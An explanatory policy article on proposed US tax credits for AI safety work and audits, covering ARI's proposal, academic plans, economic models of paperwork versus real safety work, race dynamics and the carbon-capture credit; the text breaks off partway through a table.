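# Would tax credits tied to third-party audits make AI developers safer?

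## The proposals and how such a credit would work

AI safety work is research, testing and engineering meant to keep AI systems from causing harm through misuse, malfunction or a loss of human control. Developers pay for it, but much of the benefit goes to people who are neither their owners nor their customers. Economists call such a benefit a positive externality, and they expect companies to spend too little on work that produces one. In other fields, such as medical research and clean energy, governments have often responded by lowering taxes for companies that do this kind of work.

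Since 2025, an American advocacy group and two law professors have proposed tax benefits for AI safety. Depending on the version, the benefit would go to developers that spend money on safety research, developers whose systems pass an independent check, or customers who buy AI services with a safety certificate. The proposals mainly concern frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose models. As of December 2026, no national credit of this kind is known to be in force, so nobody can yet measure its effects. A credit might fund safety work that would not otherwise happen, but it might also pay developers for work they had already planned, or for paperwork.

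### Credits, deductions and cash

A tax credit reduces the tax a company owes. A company with a $50 million tax bill and a $10 million credit pays $40 million. Deductions and exemptions instead reduce taxable income, so each saves the company only its amount times the tax rate. The US federal corporate tax rate is 21%, so a $10 million deduction saves $2.1 million.

A company that makes no profit owes no tax, so an ordinary credit gives it nothing that year. Legislators can avoid this by making the credit refundable, so that the government pays it out in cash, or transferable, so that the company can sell it to another taxpayer. This matters for AI developers because a young company may spend heavily on research for years before it makes a profit.

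The United States already subsidises research through both credits and deductions. According to Compute Law Blog's *Research and development tax rules for AI companies*, the federal research credit is worth up to 20% of qualifying expenses above a base amount, or 14% under a simplified method. Since July 2025 companies have also been able to deduct domestic research costs immediately, rather than over five years as before. These rules apply equally to research that makes a model safer and research that makes it more capable. A safety credit would make safety research cheaper relative to capability research, but the law would have to distinguish between the two, which the ordinary research credit does not require.

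The credit also needs a rule about computing power. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* describes Treasury regulations that let a company claim the research credit for rented computers only if, among other conditions, it is not their "primary user". The purpose was to stop companies from renting their own machines back to themselves. The rule suits large AI developers badly because they may be the main user of a data centre that someone else owns. If a safety credit copied the rule, much of the cost of safety experiments could fail to qualify.

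### Audits and additionality

In a third-party audit, a body independent of the developer uses non-public evidence to assess the developer or its models against stated criteria. The audit may cover how the company governs itself, how well it protects its models from theft and tampering, or how a model behaves in tests. Each kind of audit requires people to write the criteria, collect the evidence, and judge whether the evidence meets the criteria. In a tax audit, by contrast, a government examiner checks whether a company's return is correct. For a research credit, that means checking that the company spent the money and that the spending fits the legal definition.

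Neither kind of audit directly measures additionality, the share of the rewarded activity that would not have happened without the reward. An auditor can establish that forty people spent a year testing a model for dangerous capabilities, but the company's accounts do not show what it would have done without the credit. If it would have done the same testing anyway, economists call the credit a windfall. A worse case is relabelling, in which a company reports existing spending under the category that earns the credit and changes nothing else.

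Suppose a developer would spend $36 million on safety without a credit and $40 million with one, so a tenth of the spending is additional. At a rate of 25%, the government gives up $10 million in revenue for $4 million of extra safety work, or $2.50 for each extra dollar. In general, the public cost of an extra dollar is the credit rate divided by the additional share of spending. A 25% credit therefore costs less than a dollar per extra dollar of safety work only if more than a quarter of the spending is new. A higher cost could still be worth paying for valuable work, though a direct grant might then buy it for less.

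The three designs expose the government to this problem in different ways. A credit for safety spending covers a percentage of what a developer spends on qualifying work, whether or not that work makes anything safer, and the obvious way to abuse it is to relabel other spending as safety work. A credit for passing an audit ties the money to a result, since it goes only to developers that an independent auditor finds to meet a standard. But a company that already meets the standard gets the credit without changing anything, and a company far below it may not find it worthwhile to improve enough to pass. A credit for buyers increases demand for certified services by lowering their after-tax price, so its effect on safety is limited by the quality of the certification.

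### The credit for safety spending

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) offers the most concrete plan in a two-page memo, *AI Security Tax Incentive*. It asks Congress for a 25% credit on qualifying investments in AI security research and responsible development. Axios reported in March 2025 that ARI was about to press Republicans to include the credit in that year's budget package. Iskandar Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives*, a longer ARI explainer, describes how the credit would work.

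ARI begins its case with the claim that developers spend far more on capability than on safety, which it calls an investment differential. Its main example is OpenAI, which in 2023 promised 20% of its computing power to a new "superalignment" team for research on severe risks from AI, then disbanded the team less than a year later. In 2024 another OpenAI team reportedly rushed the safety evaluations of the GPT-4o model to stay ahead of competitors, and an internal analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded the company's own limits for harmful persuasion. Haykel attributes these episodes to commercial pressure, which a lower net cost of safety research could partly offset.

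Eight areas of research would qualify:

- security against attacks and unauthorised access
- alignment, meaning methods for making AI systems act in line with human values
- robustness and fail-safe mechanisms
- transparency, including methods for explaining how a model reaches its outputs
- governance and risk management
- data privacy
- fairness
- human-AI collaboration

The list is generous because it includes work that some companies have commercial reasons to do anyway. A company that sells a chatbot to businesses, for example, would do much of its work on privacy, resistance to hackers and how people interact with its product without a credit.

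ARI attaches three conditions. The developer must make a larger qualifying investment than in the previous year, publish the research findings (redacted where security requires it), and maintain a public safety framework. This framework is a document that explains how the company assesses the risks of its models and what protections it applies. The memo calls this document a Responsible Scaling Policy, while Haykel calls it a Preparedness Framework. Haykel's version adds "if-then" statements, which commit the company to particular actions if a model crosses a threshold of dangerous capability. Haykel also observes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already publish working frameworks, so the companies best placed to claim the credit might have to do little new to meet this condition. The memo recommends that the credit expire after ten years, to prompt a review.

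The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, would run the scheme. They could consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, and the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices. The scheme does not require an outside audit. Haykel comes closest by suggesting that publication would let third parties judge whether the credit is producing meaningful research. But readers of a paper can't see the accounts behind it, and the credit would not depend on their opinion. The plan doesn't require an audit of the safety framework either. An IRS examiner can confirm that the document exists and has the required headings, but checking whether the company acts on it would take an auditor with access to the company.

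Haykel illustrates the credit with a fictional developer, Matrix, which has $1 billion of income before tax and $40 million of qualifying investments. Haykel calls a quarter of those investments, $10 million, "the tax-exempt portion" that Matrix can use to reduce its tax. The phrase confuses a credit with an exemption, and a credit would save Matrix nearly five times as much. A $10 million credit would cut its federal tax from $210 million to $200 million, while exempting $10 million of income would cut it only to $207.9 million. The forum post *Tax incentives for AI safety* suggests a third form, which would let a company deduct an extra 50% of what it pays its safety researchers, on top of the normal deduction for wages. The table applies all three forms to $40 million of spending and assumes, for the extra deduction, that all of it is salaries.

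| Form of the benefit | Calculation | Tax saved | Share of the spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% credit | 25% × $40 million | $10 million | 25% |
| Exemption of the same amount | 21% × $10 million | $2.1 million | 5.25% |
| Extra 50% deduction | 21% × $20 million | $4.2 million | 10.5% |

The memo proposes a "25 percent tax credit", so the first row is probably what ARI intends. A bill would have to specify this, because a subsidy of about five cents on the dollar gives developers much less reason to hire another safety team than one of twenty-five cents. Haykel adds in a footnote that, for developers operating at a loss, the credit could be refundable, transferable or tradeable.

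The proposal is also unclear about whether the credit covers all of a company's qualifying spending or only the increase. Haykel writes that the spending condition ensures the credit rewards new investment rather than subsidising existing investment. Yet the example applies the 25% rate to all $40 million, and Haykel gives no figure for the previous year. If Matrix had spent $39 million that year, an increase of $1 million would earn it the full $10 million credit, while a credit on the increase alone would pay $250,000. In the example, the condition determines who may claim the credit but does little to exclude existing spending from the calculation.

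### The research credit, the buyer credit and recapture

Mirit Eyal-Cohen, a tax scholar, and Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, make the fuller academic case in *Racing to Safety*, which they circulated as a draft in 2025 and published in the SMU Law Review in 2026. *Racing to Safety* estimates that AI labs spend tens or even hundreds of dollars on capability for every dollar they spend on safety, and attributes this to the labs keeping the rewards of capability while the public bears the gravest risks. It proposes a credit for safety research, incentives for consumers who buy secure AI products, and the recapture of tax benefits from unsafe developers to pay for public safety work.

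Doron Narotzki, a tax scholar at the University of Akron who reviewed the draft, describes the research credit as a reward for "verifiable safety expenditures". These include training staff in secure design, research on alignment and interpretability, and testing against malicious attack. The authors concede that there is no good measure of safety comparable to drug approval. They would start with broad categories of spending that an examiner can verify, then refine the categories as the field matures, because waiting for perfect measures would favour capability in the meantime.

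In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) defends the research credit against the objection that rich companies do not need the money. Arbel models it on the US credit for developing drugs for rare diseases, which also went to well-funded companies and, Arbel argues, changed where they spent their next dollar. An AI credit would likewise matter when a research director decides where to assign the next team of engineers or cluster of chips. Arbel's example is OpenAI's superalignment team, which Arbel says received 1% to 2% of the company's computing power instead of the promised 20%. From so low a base, a modest subsidy could produce a large proportional change. But the episode can also suggest that a credit would have little effect, because OpenAI had the computing power and had publicly promised it, yet still gave the team only a fraction. If each chip was worth far more to the company in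 commercial use, a 25% discount would not have closed the gap.

Arbel's "AI Safety Usage Credit" would go to the buyers of AI services. A business choosing between two AI providers might find that only one came with a 10% tax credit per token, the fragment of text by which AI services meter use. Certification would cover properties that the market does not fully price: resistance to adversarial inputs and to deceptive behaviour, the interpretability of a model's core reasoning, and safeguards against autonomous misuse. Narotzki reports that the standards in the draft might be those of NIST or the International Organization for Standardization. Arbel accepts that a comprehensive set of criteria may not exist yet and would begin with common-sense requirements, updated once or twice a year.

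One advantage of the buyer credit is that it would give even foreign developers that pay no American tax a reason to get certified, because they would want their American customers to get the discount. Foreign appliance makers similarly redesigned their products to qualify for American energy-efficiency incentives. However, the cost of the credit depends on sales rather than safety work. A 10% credit on $1 billion of certified sales costs the government $100 million, whether the seller spent $50 million or $50,000 to earn the certificate. Sellers may also capture some of that money by raising their prices once they are certified.

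Recapture is the part of the plan that changed most visibly between draft and publication. Eyal and Arbel's 2025 draft, *Tax Levers For A Safer AI Future*, listed "escalating tax penalties for non-compliance" as a separate mechanism. According to Narotzki, these included surcharges on companies whose systems cause foreseeable harm, for instance to critical infrastructure, and recapture of earlier tax benefits after a significant safety failure. The published abstract mentions only recapture. In an ordinary clawback, the government takes back a credit because the claim was invalid from the start. Recapture goes further, because a company that claimed honestly could still lose the money if its system did harm. Unlike a surcharge, however, recapture cannot take more than a company has received, and it does not affect companies that never claimed a credit.

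All three parts need someone to distinguish real safety work from imitation. Narotzki calls this the plan's main administrative weakness, since accepted metrics are lacking and tax officials may lack the expertise to evaluate claims about AI. According to an automatically generated summary of the draft on Arbel's website (2025), the IRS would draw on its experience with research claims, require detailed safety documentation, and use industry benchmarks as they emerge. Arbel's essay says the full article includes "attestation and audit mechanisms" designed to address the difficulty of separating safety research from capability research.

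Arbel also responds to the objection itself, arguing that labs already have all the incentive they need to invest in capabilities. An elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy into capability research would therefore be irrational, especially since exposure would damage the company's reputation. This argument is persuasive about diversion, but it doesn't address relabelling, which requires no elaborate scheme. A company can describe this year's reliability engineering as robustness research and collect the credit without diverting anything.

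### Why rewards and not rules

The case for a credit over a mandate is largely political. Arbel writes that the federal government sees AI as a race with China and that the industry resists even light requirements. Arbel argues that a credit avoids both obstacles because no senator has to defend a restriction on American companies. Axios made the same point about ARI's proposal, noting that Republicans had almost no interest in new AI rules.

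Congressional procedure also favours a tax credit. Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that tax bills can pass the Senate by a simple majority through a process known as budget reconciliation, while most other bills need a supermajority to overcome a filibuster. They add that companies already know how to file tax returns and governments already know how to check them. But they are writing about taxes on AI, and some of the advantages they list don't apply to a credit. A tax can raise money for oversight, whereas a credit reduces revenue. They also favour taxation because it can target measurable activities without prescribing technical requirements for AI systems, but a credit for passing an audit requires a technical standard. Parts of the credit scheme may also be ineligible for passage by a simple majority, since Senate rules allow members to strike from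 a reconciliation bill any provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. A plain 25% credit would probably survive such a challenge, but a system for licensing AI auditors might not.

One of Arbel's arguments for subsidising research does not depend on current politics. Nobody yet knows which safety standards a law should impose, since AI has no equivalent of the three-point seat belt, and subsidised research could help to find out. The resulting practices could later inform mandates, or give courts a measure of reasonable care in negligence cases. If this is right, it favours a credit for safety spending over a credit for passing an audit, at least at first, because an auditor needs a standard to pass or fail a developer, while Congress can define categories of research before anyone knows what a safe model looks like.

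Arbel also claims that such measures have "little downside", which is harder to accept without evidence that the credit would lead developers to do work they would not otherwise do. If most of the credit went to work already under way, the government would have given up money it could have spent directly on safety research.

### A credit for passing an audit, and the state of the law

The clearest definition of a tax credit for passing an audit comes from a forecasting contest, not a bill. In September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2025) asked forecasters whether the United States or the United Kingdom would create such a credit before 1 January 2029. To count, a law must explicitly make a tax incentive conditional on passing a security audit of AI models by an independent third party. A law that covers only some of a company's models still counts. General tax breaks for cybersecurity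 or AI development do not, and a January 2026 clarification excludes US state laws.

ARI's credit would fail this test because it requires no audit. A buyer credit would probably fail too, since the money goes to the customer. The definition is also narrower than "safety". A model can be well protected against theft and tampering and still give dangerous help to its user. The question only has to identify a law, so it doesn't specify details that a legislator would have to settle: how large the benefit is, who writes the standard, who chooses and pays the auditor, and what happens when an auditor passes a company that should have failed.

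When RAND posed the question, no bill for such an incentive had moved beyond the proposal stage. Congress had by then passed the budget package that ARI had hoped to use, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025. The act let companies immediately deduct spending on all kinds of research, but it did not include ARI's credit.

Later federal bills on AI use tax credits for other purposes. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list from August 2026, includes a bill that would give employers a tax credit for 30% of the cost of training workers to use AI, up to $2,500 per employee a year. American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* includes another with a 50% credit for cybersecurity training. Neither credit depends on an audit of an AI model. Federal bills that do call for independent audits of frontier developers,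 such as the FRONTIER Act in Steptoe's list, rely on fines.

No known state law or bill offers AI developers a tax credit for passing a third-party audit, but states have tried other approaches. A California bill, SB 813, would have given a form of legal protection to developers who voluntarily obtained certification from outside panels. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that the bill stalled in that year's session and that its backers planned to return with a revised version. In spring 2026, the Illinois legislature passed a bill for annual independent audits, as Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026) reported. Carahsoft's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* now describes the audits as a requirement, with penalties of up to $3 million per violation.

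## What economic models predict

Because no tax credit for passing an AI audit exists, economists can only model how developers would respond to one. A developer could do real safety work, produce paperwork that looks like safety work, or ignore the credit. Which option is most profitable depends on the size of the credit, the cost of each option, and how often auditors catch paperwork with no real work behind it.

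### Real work, paperwork or neither

Seven quantities are enough to describe the choice. The example values are illustrative, in millions of dollars except for q, which is a probability.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| C | Credit for passing the audit | 50 |
| S | Cost of real safety work | 40 |
| B | Benefit of that work to the developer itself, such as fewer break-ins or more customers | 5 |
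| P | Cost of the paperwork | 3 |
| F | Audit fee | 2 |
| q | Chance that someone catches the paperwork | 0.2 |
| K | Penalty on top of losing the credit | 0 or 150 |

Assume for now that real work always passes. A developer that does it gains C + B − S − F. A developer that submits paperwork keeps the credit with probability 1 − q and pays the penalty with probability q, so on average it gains (1 − q)C − P − F − qK. Ignoring the credit gains nothing. The audit fee is the same for real work and paperwork, so it drops out of the comparison between them, and real work is the better choice when

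S − B − P < q(C + K)

The left side is the extra cost of real work over paperwork, minus the private benefit. The right side is the developer's expected loss from submitting paperwork. In the example, the left side is $32 million and, with no penalty, the right side is only $10 million, so paperwork is more profitable. The table shows three ways to change that.

| Case | Gain from real work | Gain from paperwork | Better choice |
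|---|---|---|---|
| Example with no penalty | 13 | 35 | Paperwork |
| Penalty of 150 | 13 | 5 | Real work |
| No penalty, credit of 160 | 123 | 123 | Tie |
| No penalty, q of 0.64 | 13 | 13 | Tie |

Raising the credit is the most expensive remedy. It would have to exceed $160 million, four times the cost of the work, because each extra $10 million adds $10 million to the gain from real work but also $8 million to the expected gain from paperwork. A penalty costs the government nothing if developers respond by doing the work. A better auditor also helps, but without a penalty the auditor would have to catch almost two-thirds of the fakes.

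A developer whose safety work brings in more than it costs (B > S) would do the work without the credit. It would claim the credit anyway and gain $48 million after the audit fee. The credit leads to extra safety work only from developers whose net cost (S − B) is between zero and $13 million with no penalty, or between zero and $43 million with the $150 million penalty. Developers with a higher net cost would submit paperwork instead of doing the work. Only a penalty above $175 million would make them better off not applying.

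Auditors also sometimes fail developers who did the real work. Suppose this happens with probability f, and the developer then loses the credit and pays the penalty. The right side of the inequality becomes (q − f)(C + K), so the incentive to do real work depends on how much more often auditors fail paperwork than real work. Even with the $150 million penalty, paperwork becomes the better choice again once auditors fail more than 4% of honest developers.

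### What determines the chance of getting caught

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same kind of inequality to companies that handle personal data and breaks the chance of detection into parts. If an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots 80% of the faults in those 8, the audit has a 32% chance of finding any given fault. Over three annual audits, the chance rises to 68.6%.

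In the example, that would be just enough to make real work the better choice without any penalty, provided that the auditor doesn't miss the same fault each year for the same reason and that a developer caught in the third year also loses the credits for the first two. A clawback that covers earlier years can therefore partly replace a penalty, if the government enforces it.

The model also treats q as fixed, although auditors decide how hard to look. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes a result from the theory of inspections called the "paradox of penalties". If checking is costly, auditors tend to check just often enough that developers gain no more by cheating than by complying. In the example, this means a q of 0.64 with no penalty and 0.16 with a penalty of $150 million. The heavier penalty makes auditors check less, and the amount of cheating depends on what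 auditors gain by finding it. In laboratory experiments, inspectors do check less when penalties rise, but offenders respond to the penalties more than the theory predicts. A law could limit the problem by specifying how thorough the audit must be.

Auditors may also have reasons not to look for problems. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that, under several American proposals for certifying AI, developers would choose and pay their own certifiers. Researchers have measured how often auditors in other industries pass firms that should fail, but no comparable figure is known for AI developers.

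In reality, developers can also do some safety work and then stop. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a company that sells an AI system and separately chooses how much evidence to provide about it and how much to do to prevent harm. The company provides exactly the minimum evidence that buyers require, because more evidence costs money and helps regulators penalise it. How much it does to prevent harm depends on the penalties it expects.

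In Burnat and Davidson's numerical example, the system would cause harm with probability 0.6 if the company did nothing. If customers find it hard to switch suppliers and there are no independent audits, the probability falls only to 0.37, even though the company meets every visible requirement. Easier switching lowers it to 0.27, and adding a strong independent audit lowers it to zero. Burnat and Davidson chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, and they warn that an audit captured by the company under review would add little. A tax credit would have the same problem if the auditor saw only the documents the developer chose to show.

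Putting auditors' own pay at risk can make them check more carefully. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market of private regulators, which are companies licensed to check AI developers for the government. Each regulator can invest in good tools, which catch 60% of unsafe developers in the main simulations, or save the money and catch none. The paper compares two ways for the government to pay regulators. A "bounty" rewards a regulator for each unsafe developer it catches. A "vigilant" incentive pays every regulator but takes the money back from any that misses an unsafe developer.

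In the model, a bounty for catching unsafe developers fails because developers can see how good their regulator is and behave safely when it is good. A good regulator then catches nobody and earns no bounty, so it stops investing in good tools, and developers become unsafe again. The vigilant incentive avoids this by paying regulators for deterrence even when there is nobody to catch. It needs to be only slightly larger than the extra cost of good tools. In the simulations, a payment of 1.2 against an extra cost of 1 led many regulators, but not all, to invest. Much larger payments led regulators to be strict even where the risks were low.

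This result suggests that a tax credit should put the auditor's fee at risk as well as the developer's credit. But the scheme works only if the government can later find out what a regulator missed, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that this requires a capable public monitor. Their model also assigns developers to regulators, so a strict regulator doesn't lose clients to a lenient one. If developers could choose their regulator, regulators might be lenient to keep clients, even at the risk of losing a fee.

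### Subsidies in a race

The models so far consider each developer alone, but frontier developers compete, and a subsidy to one can change what the others do. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race in which each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, so one with twice the performance of its only rival wins two times out of three. A disaster cancels the prize and harms everyone. The paper then computes equilibria, outcomes in which no developer can do better by changing only its own choice.

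In one economic model, cheaper computing power can make identical developers less safe. This happens when θ > α/β, where α and β measure how fast safety and performance grow with the computing power spent on each, and θ measures how much higher performance makes safety harder to achieve. If safety and performance grow equally fast, developers become less safe when a 1% rise in performance reduces safety by more than 1%. The ordinary research tax credit resembles cheaper computing power because it lowers the cost of both safety and performance research.

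A huge subsidy to a single developer makes a disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can be careful without falling behind. A modest subsidy can make a disaster more likely, because the rivals cut corners to keep up. This can happen even when the subsidised developer cares somewhat more about safety than its rivals do. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's plain-language summary, concludes that changing prices alone is not a promising way to improve safety, and that a discount for passing a safety audit is "probably much better".

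The same three authors tested that idea in a follow-up paper, which Jensen summarizes in *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*. They compared a subsidy that developers can use only for safety research, a subsidy for developers whose plans meet a safety threshold, and a penalty for developers whose plans miss it. According to the summary, all three improve safety more than a general subsidy for computing. The threshold subsidy and the penalty can be "significantly more effective" than the subsidy for safety research, both in cost and in the safety they produce.

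Paying a credit only to developers that meet a threshold can strengthen the incentive to do more safety work. The developer in the earlier example would spend $36 million on safety without a credit and $40 million with a 25% credit for safety spending. The last $4 million earns it only $1 million of the $10 million credit. If it instead received $10 million for meeting a standard that costs $40 million to meet, the last $4 million of work would earn the whole $10 million. For the same public cost, the incentive to do that work would be ten times as strong, but so would the incentive to fake it.

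The threshold subsidy in this research also differs from a credit for safety work in two ways. It applies to all of a developer's spending, including spending on capability, so it is worth much more. It also relies on a third party to examine spending plans and certify those that meet the threshold, so the comparison leaves out developers that don't follow their certified plans. However, any developer that would reach the threshold with the subsidy can qualify, which reduces the danger of favouring one careful developer while its rivals grow reckless.

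An older model supports rewards for a different reason. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) simulates a race in which developers can skip precautions to go faster. Punishing unsafe developers can reduce risk, but it can also hold back innovation where the risks are low. Rewarding safe ones avoids that problem in several scenarios. However, the model's rewards come from other developers and make the recipient faster, so they resemble shared staff or knowledge more than a tax credit.

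*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) focuses mainly on speed. In its model, three AI companies race from AI that automates software engineering for AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company devotes half of its computing power to capability research and 5% to safety. They finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. Gan takes these starting figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents them as illustrations rather than estimates.

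If every company in the model has to raise its safety share to 10%, the risk falls only to 67.5%, and at 25% it falls to 53.6%. The companies respond to the lower danger by racing faster. A limit on capability research that applies to every company lengthens the race to 69 months and cuts the risk to about 6%. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which six AI and chip companies promised internal controls and outside audits. Such audits can increase safety effort, but they don't change how much each company gains from getting ahead.

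A tax credit for safety has the same limitation, because it rewards safety work without making speed less profitable. It would also pay signatories of the accord for audits they have already promised. But the model probably exaggerates how much companies would speed up. Gan leaves customer revenue out of the companies' goals, so when safety takes 25% of their computing power, they put the remaining 75% into research and leave nothing for customers. Companies that depend on sales would have less room to accelerate.

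Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) gives a more encouraging result about how safety affects speed. In its model, two firms can vary their speed over time, and the leader can pause until safety catches up. Faster safety progress makes pausing more likely in equilibrium, probably because the pauses can be shorter. Gan's companies can't coordinate pauses this way because each chooses one research share for the whole race. But even in Fudenberg and Koh's model, very fast safety progress never rules out an equilibrium in which both firms race. A credit that speeds up safety research might therefore help firms slow down together, but it wouldn't guarantee that they do.

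### When customers do safety work too

Models of catastrophe leave out most of the harms that AI causes in everyday business, such as a chatbot giving a traveller false legal advice. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies these smaller harms in a market where one developer sells access to a model and several competing firms build products on it. Both the developer and the firms can pay for more safety training. The firms bear the cost of accidents, while the developer benefits from safety only by charging more for a safer model. The developer may therefore invest too little in safety even to maximise the industry's total profit.

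Tsoy finds that audits with minimum standards, fines for accidents and subsidies can all raise safety. Audits and fines cost the government little, but they reduce profits and could drive companies away from the technology. Subsidies raise profits, but at public expense. Tsoy suggests that higher taxes on the same companies could pay for part of a subsidy to the developer.

The effect of a subsidy depends on who receives it. While the firms still do some safety training of their own, they cut back whenever the developer does more, and total safety stays the same. A credit for developers would then produce real, auditable safety work without making the products safer, and only a subsidy to the firms would raise total safety. If the developer already does so much that the firms do none, a credit for the developer does improve safety.

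Tsoy's formulas also give an estimate of the increase in safety work. In that second case, a 25% credit multiplies the developer's safety work by about (1/0.75)^(1/(1 + ρβ)), where ρ measures how well the developer's training data suit the firms' uses and β measures how quickly accidents fall as the data grow. Both are positive, so the increase is always less than a third. Less than a quarter of the subsidised spending is therefore new, and each extra dollar of safety work costs the government more than a dollar. If ρβ is 0.5, for example, safety work rises by 21% and each extra dollar costs about $1.43. These estimates apply to a developer that already does a good deal of safety work, and they assume that nobody relabels other spending as safety work.

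Tsoy's result depends heavily on that last assumption, perfect enforcement, which means that audits and fines are strong enough to make cheating pointless. In the three-way model, this means that q(C + K) is always large enough. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks, which are the main reason for many proposals to subsidise safety. Even for everyday harms, small changes in the set-up can reverse a result. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, find that a weak safety standard can make AI less safe. Tsoy's model shows no such effect, which Tsoy attributes to differences in how the two models treat costs and competition.

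### Is the money large enough?

In all these models, the subsidy can be as large as it needs to be, but the credit in ARI's own example comes to $10 million. A leading developer with revenue of $50 billion a year, a plausible figure for 2026, would take in that much in less than two hours. Even the $50 million credit in the three-way example would be only 0.1% of its annual revenue.

The size of the credit relative to revenue matters most when safety requires a delay. If an audit finds a serious problem and the developer holds back a new model for six weeks, it may lose sales to competitors. Losing 5% of revenue over that period would cost about $290 million, or 29 times the $10 million credit. Losing only 1% would still cost $58 million. These figures overstate the lost profit, because the developer also saves the cost of serving the customers it loses, but they leave out any lasting damage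 to its competitive position. The developer would need about $1.15 billion of qualifying safety spending for a 25% credit to be worth $290 million.

Arbel argues that a company's total revenue is irrelevant to many decisions because the credit lowers the cost of each additional dollar of spending. A 25% credit reduces the net cost of a $1 million safety experiment to $750,000, which changes the decision if the company values the experiment at between $750,000 and $1 million. A company that values it at less still won't run it, and one that values it at more would have run it anyway, so the credit is a windfall. The credit's effect depends on how many experiments fall within that range, which nobody knows.

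The range is narrower when computing power is scarce. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), extra computing power for safety has to come from customers or capability research. The paper quotes a filing in which Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" and reports that demand has historically exceeded capacity. Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour to run and customers would pay $4 for that hour's output. An hour of safety research then costs the company $4 in lost sales, but a 25% credit on its spending returns only 50 cents, or 12.5% of what it gave up. A developer that relabelled capability research as safety research would give up nothing and, if nobody noticed, still collect the 50 cents.

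Arbel adds that legislators could raise the subsidy if AI continues to advance quickly. A higher subsidy would make more experiments worthwhile, but in the three-way model it would also make paperwork more profitable unless auditors improved too. A credit for each additional dollar spent would still have little influence on an all-or-nothing decision, such as whether to postpone a model.

Anthropic made a decision of that kind in 2026 without a tax credit. In an essay published on 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain a trained model. Anthropic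 also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects that included alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows what the delay will cost. It didn't affect the models already on sale, and the company may make up some of the lost time before the next release. If that release slips by six weeks, the cost could be in the range of the estimates above, far more than a $10 million credit. Anthropic evidently expected enough benefit, whether in security, reputation or a lower risk of disaster, to go ahead without a subsidy.

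A credit for safety spending would probably have paid Anthropic for a staff transfer it chose to make without one. If each of the 100 employees costs $1 million a year, an assumed figure, and all their new work qualifies, a 25% credit would be worth $25 million a year. Other developers may value caution less, and their choices matter more for the total risk. In Gan's model of a race between three companies, when one almost stops its capability research, the other two respond by slowing down only partly, and the three together achieve 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring.

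## Government checks on the carbon capture credit

The chance of catching a false claim for a tax credit, which economic modellers simply assume, depends in practice on who holds the evidence, how many people check it, and whether they check before or after the government pays. Since 2008, section 45Q of the US tax code has given a credit to companies that capture carbon dioxide and keep it out of the atmosphere. The IRS grants the credit but relies on evidence reviewed by other agencies or private engineers. A credit for passing an AI audit would work in much the same way.

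### What the credit pays for

The credit is currently worth $85 per metric ton for carbon captured at a source such as a power station or cement works, and $180 per ton for carbon taken directly from the air. These figures come from *Carbon Capture Tax Credit* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Companies that don't meet rules on wages and apprenticeships get a fifth as much. A plant can claim for 12 years, so one that stored a million tons a year at $85 would earn about $1 billion in total. In 2018 Congress removed a limit on the total number of tons that could earn the credit, so the cost to the government now depends on how much companies capture.

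A company can pump the captured carbon into deep rock for permanent storage, turn it into a product such as concrete or fuel, or inject it into an ageing oil field to push out more oil. This last use is called enhanced oil recovery, and part of the carbon stays underground with each injection. The United States had 33 capture plants in March 2026, and about half supplied carbon for oil recovery.

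For permanent storage, the company needs a monitoring plan that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has approved. The plan explains how the company will measure the carbon at that site, watch for leaks and respond to them. Each year the company also reports to the EPA how much carbon it stored, calculated by mass balance (what went into the ground minus what came out). The EPA checks these reports and publishes the parts that are not confidential.

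### Claims without an approved plan

In November 2019 Senator Robert Menendez asked why companies were claiming the credit for more carbon than they had reported to the EPA. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (2020), whose office oversees the IRS, replied the following April. The office's staff searched tax returns for 2010 to 2019 and found that 672 taxpayers had claimed just over $1 billion in credits. Ten of them had claimed more than $1 million each and together accounted for 99.9% of the money. The staff then checked whether those ten had an approved plan when they made each claim.

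| Claims by the ten largest claimants, 2010–2019 | Tax returns | Credits claimed |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 30 | Over $1 billion |
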